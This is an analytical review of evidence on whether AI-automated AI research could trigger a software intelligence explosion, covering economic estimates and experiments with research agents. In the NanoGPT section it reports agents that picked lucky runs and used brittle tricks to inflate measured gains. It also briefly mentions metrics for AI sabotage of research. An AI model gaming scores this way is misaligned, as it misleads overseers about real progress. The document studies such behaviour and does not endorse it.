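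Under the compute-and-data hypothesis, the yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index is less likely to double. The index has risen by about the same number of points for each doubling of effective compute, so doubling the yearly gain would require squaring the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite yearly growth of 4- to 5-fold in training compute and about 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency, which makes effective compute grow about 13.5-fold. Squaring that gives roughly 180-fold, so if efficiency kept tripling, training compute would have to grow about 60-fold in a year. One company might manage that once, and a rich new source of training data could also make the index rise faster, so a 20% chance of a doubling seems fair.

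Multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of the observation under that hypothesis gives 0.14, 0.24 and 0.08. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.46, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the probabilities after a further two years with or without a second doubling, assuming compute and data grew no faster in that time.

| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of one doubling | After one doubling | Chance of a second | If a second comes | If none comes |
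|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained explosion | 20% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 66% | 17% |
| Fizzle | 40% | 60% | 52% | 15% | 28% | 61% |
| Compute and data | 40% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 6% | 22% |

The first doubling raises the probability of the explosion by 10 percentage points and that of the fizzle by 12, nearly all of it taken from the compute-and-data hypothesis. The likelihood ratio between the explosion and the fizzle is only 70 to 60, or about 1.2, and the fizzle is still more likely. A second doubling has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the same pair. If it didn't happen, the probability of the explosion would fall to 17%, slightly below where it started.

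Even with different numbers, it would be hard to get a large ratio from the first doubling, because a fizzle also starts with an acceleration, which later dies away.

Learning the cause of the doubling wouldn't help much to distinguish an explosion from a fizzle either, because AI causes the early acceleration in both. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If that is right, it is further evidence against the compute-and-data hypothesis.

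Selection also weakens the evidence, because people pay most attention to whichever company is speeding up. Suppose that, on the compute-and-data hypothesis, each of five leading companies had an independent 10% chance of doubling its slope. The chance that at least one did so would be 41%, so finding one would favour the explosion over that hypothesis by a factor of at most 2.4, instead of the 3.5 in the example.

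### Published lists of indicators

Researchers have published several lists of what to measure, and some would separate these hypotheses better than others. Toner and colleagues drew 14 indicators from the workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted. Three are broad abilities: finishing long tasks, coping with messy ones, and learning new facts and skills on the job. Four are kinds of benchmark, ordered from engineering through experiments and ideas to research strategy. The other seven come from inside companies and include the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI and how long a company keeps its best model to itself.

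CSET marks three of these as valuable and easy to collect now: the length of tasks AI can finish, direct measurements of the pace of AI research, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. Measuring the pace of research would test for acceleration most directly. The ladder could give earlier warning, because AI systems acquire abilities before companies use those abilities. But Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, where progress might not show until shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

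Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also propose 14 metrics, but theirs are meant to show how much of AI research is automated, whether safety research is keeping up, and whether people can still oversee the work. Four of the metrics, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage real research, deal only with oversight. Of the 14, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score tracks overall progress most directly. Chan and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because the compute needed to reach 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best score anyone achieved stayed at 75%. The metric also doesn't show whether AI caused the gain.

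Several of Toner and colleagues' other metrics would move in the same direction under rival hypotheses. Compute's share of research spending would rise if AI replaced staff, but also if a company bought more chips for bigger training runs. Researcher headcount is even harder to interpret, because it could fall as AI takes over the work or rise because people become more valuable until automation is complete. Toner and colleagues add that in a fast takeover, AI might sideline employees before hiring patterns changed.

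Cunningham and colleagues list the quantities needed to test whether their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is met. Their list is the most useful for separating the hypotheses because the condition sets a threshold that the measured values could fall short of. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending divides among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, and how much of the research AI contributes.

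Estimates of r depend on how research spending is divided among inputs, because the growth of research effort is an average of the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple in a year, while the compute for running AI researchers grows 100-fold. If running AI accounts for 1% of research spending, r is about 0.97, but if it accounts for 10%, r is about 0.76. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but growth alone isn't enough to determine the current share of spending.

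Cunningham and colleagues also suggest ways to find out whether labour can replace compute. A company could give its teams random amounts of each, which would be expensive, though using AI labour instead of human labour would make it cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If labour and compute have equal weight, doubling labour alone raises research input by 33% when the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, and by 46% when σ is 2. Few managers could give estimates precise enough to tell those apart. Asking about ten times the labour would be better, because that multiplies research input by 1.8 when σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 when σ is 2.

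Most of this information belongs to the companies. Toner and colleagues describe the companies' disclosures as patchy, and note that a company trying to attract investment may have reasons to be selective. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Even an outside review doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment of its acceleration, then redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

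## Estimates of research returns and compute bottlenecks from past data

Economists lack the companies' own records, so they estimate r and σ from public information such as published papers, chip prices and job advertisements. They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Both rates are hard to measure, and estimates of r so far include values above and below 1.

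### Estimates of r

The method comes from research on older technologies, including 2020 work by economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how ideas get harder to find. The value of r can be high even when ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Chip research got harder, but each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. These figures count all research spending, including equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour grows, the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

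Before 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to several kinds of software. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field as the input, Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill later used counts of published papers to estimate r for language models.

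| Field | Research input | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | Researchers | 3.5 | not given |
| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | Researchers | 1.6 | not given |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | Researchers | 1.1 | not given |
| Computer chess | Researchers | 0.8 | not given |

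Most of these estimates of r are above 1, including the one for language models, which matters most. But a count of papers is a crude measure of research input. The Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, uses a component inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. If research in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than language research, total research input grew more slowly than the paper count did, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

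Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input by OpenAI's staff and compute spending since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, their guess at its share of research spending, which makes research input grow about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency roughly tripled each year. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency (1.1) by that of research input (1.15) gives an r of about 0.96.

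The tripling is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly efficiency gain that range from 3-fold to 20-fold, most with error bars spanning a factor of 20 or more. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Putting those numbers into the OpenAI calculation gives an r of 2.0 for the best guess, 0.6 for the low end and 3.4 for the high end.

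The estimates differ partly because there are few models to compare. The most direct method is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that gain for a year would make software more than 200 million times as efficient, which is implausible.

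Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The estimate of a tripling assumes that all companies had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill argues that without this assumption, growth could be up to nine times slower.

Even a precise estimate of r would depend on an equation that economists have tested only on growth of a few percent a year. The equation puts no limit on how much research can go on at once, so it implies that enough researchers could improve software without limit almost immediately. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on parallel research, and r alone then doesn't determine whether progress explodes.

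### Opposite estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year.

Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change the ratio. In the regression, σ is the percentage rise in compute per researcher for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

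The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) with raw compute as the input, and −0.10 with the number of near-frontier experiments as the input. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

A made-up example shows how the same behaviour can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a fixed staff uses 300 times as much of it. Compute per researcher has risen far more than its price has fallen, so σ is about 2.5. But suppose the company's largest training run also grew 300-fold. An experiment near that size now costs 30 times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs as many per researcher as before, so σ is zero when measured with these experiments.

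Whitfill and Wu note that if the raw-compute version were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every observation, so the data could not show a company changing it in response to prices. Research compute is also exactly proportional to training compute, so a regression that includes training compute was likely to give a σ near zero whatever its true value. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version "could be badly wrong" for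 this reason.

The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 10% share of compute for final training runs at the same company in the same year. That would mean several times more compute went to experiments than to final runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

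The raw-compute estimate relies on the same ratio and varies considerably. It is 2.30 for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, and 1.49 for the years from 2020. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe that result as qualitatively similar to the rest, but it is the only one of these three estimates below the threshold of 1.

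### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Estimates of r assume that research produced all the growth in efficiency, but some of it may have come from training larger models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

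They started with a small, modern Transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for other improvements, the total gain was still less than a factor of 100.

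Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. They extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Training models on more data relative to their size gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that they could reconstruct.

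The Transformer was a single invention, made in 2017, but its measured benefit kept growing because companies kept training larger models. To an economist estimating r, this growth looks like a steady stream of discoveries. With computation fixed at 10^16 floating-point operations (FLOP), better algorithms might have produced only about a 20-fold gain.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* converts this into a growth rate, using somewhat larger figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That change would lower an r of 1.9 to about 1. Nearly all the remaining growth comes from the invention of the Transformer, so r would be far lower over a period without a discovery of that size.

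The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the baseline. Consider a series of ever larger models that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, so a company that used LSTMs as its baseline could report fast progress for years without discovering any new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage over ordinary Transformers as a constant factor of two, which implies no growth, though Forethought cites two papers in which this advantage also increases with scale.

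These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the original paper projected its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress directly from records of real models, but it had too few models to test whether the gains depend on scale.

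Finding new algorithms may also depend on the scale of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This counts against an explosion on fixed hardware. But Forethought suggests that each new scale of compute may make new algorithms available. If so, an explosion that began after a big increase in compute might draw on many ideas that nobody had yet been able to test, and past estimates of r would be a poor guide in either direction.

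### Testing new algorithms at the old compute level

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms inflate r, but argues the effect is probably small. The inflation depends on how much compute grows between when an algorithm is discovered and when its benefit is measured. Training compute can grow many thousandfold over a decade, but it has grown only a few-fold if a company compares its new algorithms with last year's.

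Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and three times the compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training an equally good model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports that its algorithms became about 3.3 times as efficient.

To remove the effect of scale, Davidson proposes that the company also train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP, the old compute level. It would then work out how much compute the 2025 algorithms need to match this smaller model. In the example, they need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain is 2.5-fold. On the logarithmic scale that determines r, this is about three-quarters of the original gain, so an r of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4.

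That is a much smaller correction than Forethought's. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how the correction works, so the real one could be larger or smaller. Davidson is also guessing at how companies calculate the efficiency gains behind rumours of 10-fold progress a year. The reply doesn't solve the problem for older estimates of r that rely on a decade of efficiency growth, because training compute grew enormously over that decade.

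The test would still be well worth running. Companies could do it whenever they release a model, for less than the cost of the main training run, and Davidson asks them to publish the results. The test wouldn't remove every effect of compute, because researchers would have used a growing stock of chips to find the 2026 algorithms. A large gain at the old compute level would be good evidence that algorithms can improve without larger training runs, but weaker evidence that research can continue at the same pace without more chips for experiments.

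### How much progress comes from data

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include the benefits of better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and algorithms for 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a published recipe for building a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. The text ranged from web pages recommended by Reddit users to a much larger collection chosen by a classifier trained to recognise useful data. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

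At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. The small contribution from models fits Gundlach and colleagues' findings, since Transformers were already in use by 2019 and later changes to them did little at small scale.

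Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that a test at a fixed small scale doesn't measure. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. The split could therefore be quite different at the scale of the leading companies.

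The effect on r depends on where the better data came from. If researchers found better ways to filter existing text, the gain came from research, and AI could plausibly produce more of it. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data. But some of the gain came from collecting more of the internet, and companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Economists who count only researchers and chips leave out that spending, so they credit research with gains that came partly from buying data.

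Some data on efficiency gains also leaves out part of the compute used to achieve them. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This apparent 30-fold gain in efficiency excludes the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, which would allow a company to run more AI researchers, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the one it copies.

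### Inputs that grew together

Even perfect measurements of past efficiency growth might not show what caused it. Compute, staff and spending on data all rose steadily at the same time, so many different explanations fit equally well.

With OpenAI's figures, the estimate of r for labour depends heavily on what caused the threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If growth in staff caused all of it, r is about 1.3, and AI researchers could set off an explosion on fixed hardware. If growth in compute caused all of it, extra labour has no effect. Ho and Whitfill's weights lie between these extremes. With σ equal to 1 and a weight of two-thirds on compute, labour's share of the returns is a third of 0.96, or 0.32. The same correction would lower their estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the top of its 90% range from 3.2 to just over 1.

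Data from periods or teams in which one input grew much faster than the others would help to choose between these, whereas more years of similar growth wouldn't. For instance, if a company's staff doubled while its compute stayed flat, the change in its rate of progress would give evidence about both r and σ.

### What would narrow the range

For research on a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 for r still looks reasonable, though lower values are possible if most past progress came from compute. σ could be anywhere from about 0 to about 2.6. The Epoch AI essay concludes that the evidence on scale makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, but still possible. Tadepalli's model, which leaves out the compute needed for experiments, produced an explosion in 49% of simulations run across the plausible values of its inputs. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency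 accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result.

Davidson's test would therefore be the most useful measurement for r. Suppose a company's research input keeps growing 3.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's did under Ho and Whitfill's weights. If labour can easily replace compute, lasting acceleration requires r above 1, which means a yearly efficiency gain of more than 3.2-fold at the old compute level. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has a two-thirds weight in research input, r has to be above 3, which requires a gain of about 32-fold a year. If σ is well below 1, no realistic gain would be enough. A measured gain of 10-fold would point to an explosion in the first case and a fizzle in the other two.

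A single year's result from that test wouldn't determine σ. Determining it would require companies to publish how many research staff they had each year and how much compute they used for experiments, separately from final training runs. Whitfill and Wu could then rerun both regressions without assuming a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. Repeating Patel and Han's experiment with far more compute would also help, by showing whether data still accounts for most of the gain at the scale where companies train their best models.

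## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

Compute, staff and AI tools grew together in the past, but an experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed. Most experiments so far have done this on a small scale, by comparing some combination of people with AI, people without it, and AI alone on similar tasks.

### Developers with and without AI

The best-known of these experiments is already dated because it tested AI tools from early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it at METR with 16 developers and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had described the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't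 make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting a cut of nearly 40%.

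The slowdown may have been small, since the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned that it might not occur in other settings or with later models. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is harder to dismiss. They believed they took 20% less time with AI, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% more, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Staff surveys at AI companies rely on the same kind of self-assessment.

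METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. By then METR had stopped trusting the method, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

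A made-up example shows how much a trial's result can depend on which tasks developers submit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and 10% less time with it, and two tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. (One participant described avoiding tasks of the second kind.) AI cuts the developer's working time over all ten tasks by 67%, but if the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 10%.

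In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the tasks that developers did submit and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to help a lot. METR thinks its raw figures probably understate the true speedup, but considers them only very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

METR is considering other designs, such as shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would stop people holding back tasks but make keen AI users even less willing to join. Finding a control group gets harder as developers rely more on AI. Their reluctance to work without AI isn't good evidence that it helps, because the developers in the first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them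 down.

### Research with a score to improve

Maintaining open-source software is only distantly related to AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a more closely related task by asking agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth.

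Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, got a score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the method failed to improve on even one of them. Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on that benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

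For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favored the agents. They could learn from each result, while the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct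 comparison.

They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own approach. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to begin. But people had already chosen the problems and the benchmarks for success, and the agents mostly followed the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

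In a test closer to recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 therefore did much of the work of aligning a slightly stronger model, although it had been optimising for the same audit used to measure the result. Better behaviour on the audit doesn't make Opus 4.8 a better researcher, so this isn't yet a self-improvement loop.

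### Agents and people at equal cost

Comparisons like these depend heavily on how much each side may spend. Agents tend to beat people on small budgets, because they quickly find the easy improvements, but fall behind on large budgets. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure based on this pattern, called the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would.

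METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance in the least time. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

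METR then gave six models up to about $10,000 each for computing and let them work alone for several days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their programs, so they had only been picking out lucky runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest. After spending $3,300, it had made training about 1.3% faster, which is what people would have achieved for that sum. It finished with a gain of about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4%.

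The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain was worth keeping. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training at the exact moment the model reached the target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help much with other models.

The horizon is uncertain because nobody knows the human cost well. If people could find a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR argues that comparisons between models are more robust, and the models kept roughly the same order under all three assumptions. The measure also covers only agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better than either people or agents alone.

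If agents' results never fell below what people could achieve for the same money, even at large budgets, there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions. The horizon's disappearance would be easy to recognise on a public problem like NanoGPT, but a company could cause it there just by training its models on the contest.

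The contest also gives evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The human effort needed for a 1% improvement stayed roughly constant while training time halved, which would mean φ is close to 1. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of human effort are rough. Both contestants had spent only a few thousand dollars on computing, and one said "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is to be expected when an experiment takes two minutes, but it may not be true at companies whose experiments take days.

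### Research without a score

Much of AI research has no score to improve, so researchers have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this kind of work, using a method called shadow evaluation. Agents running on Opus 4.8 were each given the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. There were two such papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar kinds of input. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

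The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including renting and repairing GPU machines, running hundreds of experiments and obtaining reviews over the web. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

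More time probably wouldn't have helped the agents. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent used up its budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

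Twelve of the collaborators made predictions beforehand. Their median probability of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections weren't a great surprise. Nearly all expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but they didn't.

This evidence comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The scores were low enough that a more lenient reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too. A bigger limitation is that companies have since released several stronger models.

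Epoch AI has tested some of these newer models on its own staff's work, which ranges from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, Hong again tested six models. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

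Hong and colleagues suggest that models can do well on benchmarks and still fall short at real work because benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch AI's tasks also require models to gather context, use tools and cope with the complexity of a real job. But only some of these tasks involve research, so the results are weaker evidence about research ability than the shadow evaluations are.

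### Judging which research is worth doing

If AI could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents. The rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' study are weak evidence of this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewers did, however, find many of the same faults as the human experts.

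*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability more directly. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was highly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that researcher preferred an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the confident researcher 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even Fable 5 was only just above chance.

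TASTE may make the models look worse than they are. Before discussion or any filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so many of the proposals had no obvious ranking. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. And because the models are scored on agreement with the researchers, a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever they were wrong.

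*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models identified the right topics and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared, which makes it less likely that the models had found good ideas that people missed.

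### Whether the gap blocks self-improvement

Agents are now good at AI research when they can check their progress against a score, and much worse when they have to choose a direction or judge the result. People disagree about how much this matters for an intelligence explosion.

A company might not need agents to choose research directions. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined measures. They accept that the skills they tested may not be essential for speeding up that development. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods at a scale people can't match, and people then refine what the agents find. Even *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, says that automating engineering alone could speed up AI research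 to a worrying degree.

The counterargument is that good judgement saves compute. Suppose one in 10 of an expert's ideas works, but only one in 40 of an agent's. In the NanoGPT contest, where a test takes two minutes, the agent can make up the difference by testing four times as many ideas. But METR points out that confirming an improvement to a frontier model's pretraining may take millions of dollars of compute. A company can't afford to waste many such tests, so poor judgement would slow the agent most where compute is scarcest. How much the gap matters therefore depends partly on whether cheap, small experiments can replace expensive ones, which is also the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two versions of σ.

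Research could still accelerate greatly even if the gap lasted. In Tadepalli's model, if choosing research directions is an indispensable tenth of the work and only people can do it, AI could raise research output up to tenfold before the acceleration levelled off.

The gap could also hold back safety research more than capabilities research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research that is hard to supervise can produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A false claim about how to make models more capable will often fail in the next big training run, but a false claim that a model is safe may not face such a test until it is too late.

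Repeating the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models would show whether the gap is closing. If agents kept failing them while progress in capabilities accelerated for two years without faster growth in compute or staff, the gap was never much of a barrier. If agents began to pass but progress didn't accelerate, something else must have been holding research back.

### From single tasks to a whole laboratory

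None of these experiments measures how much AI speeds up an entire company, partly because tasks depend on one another, so a gain on one may only move the bottleneck. Another problem is that researchers in a company share the same chips.

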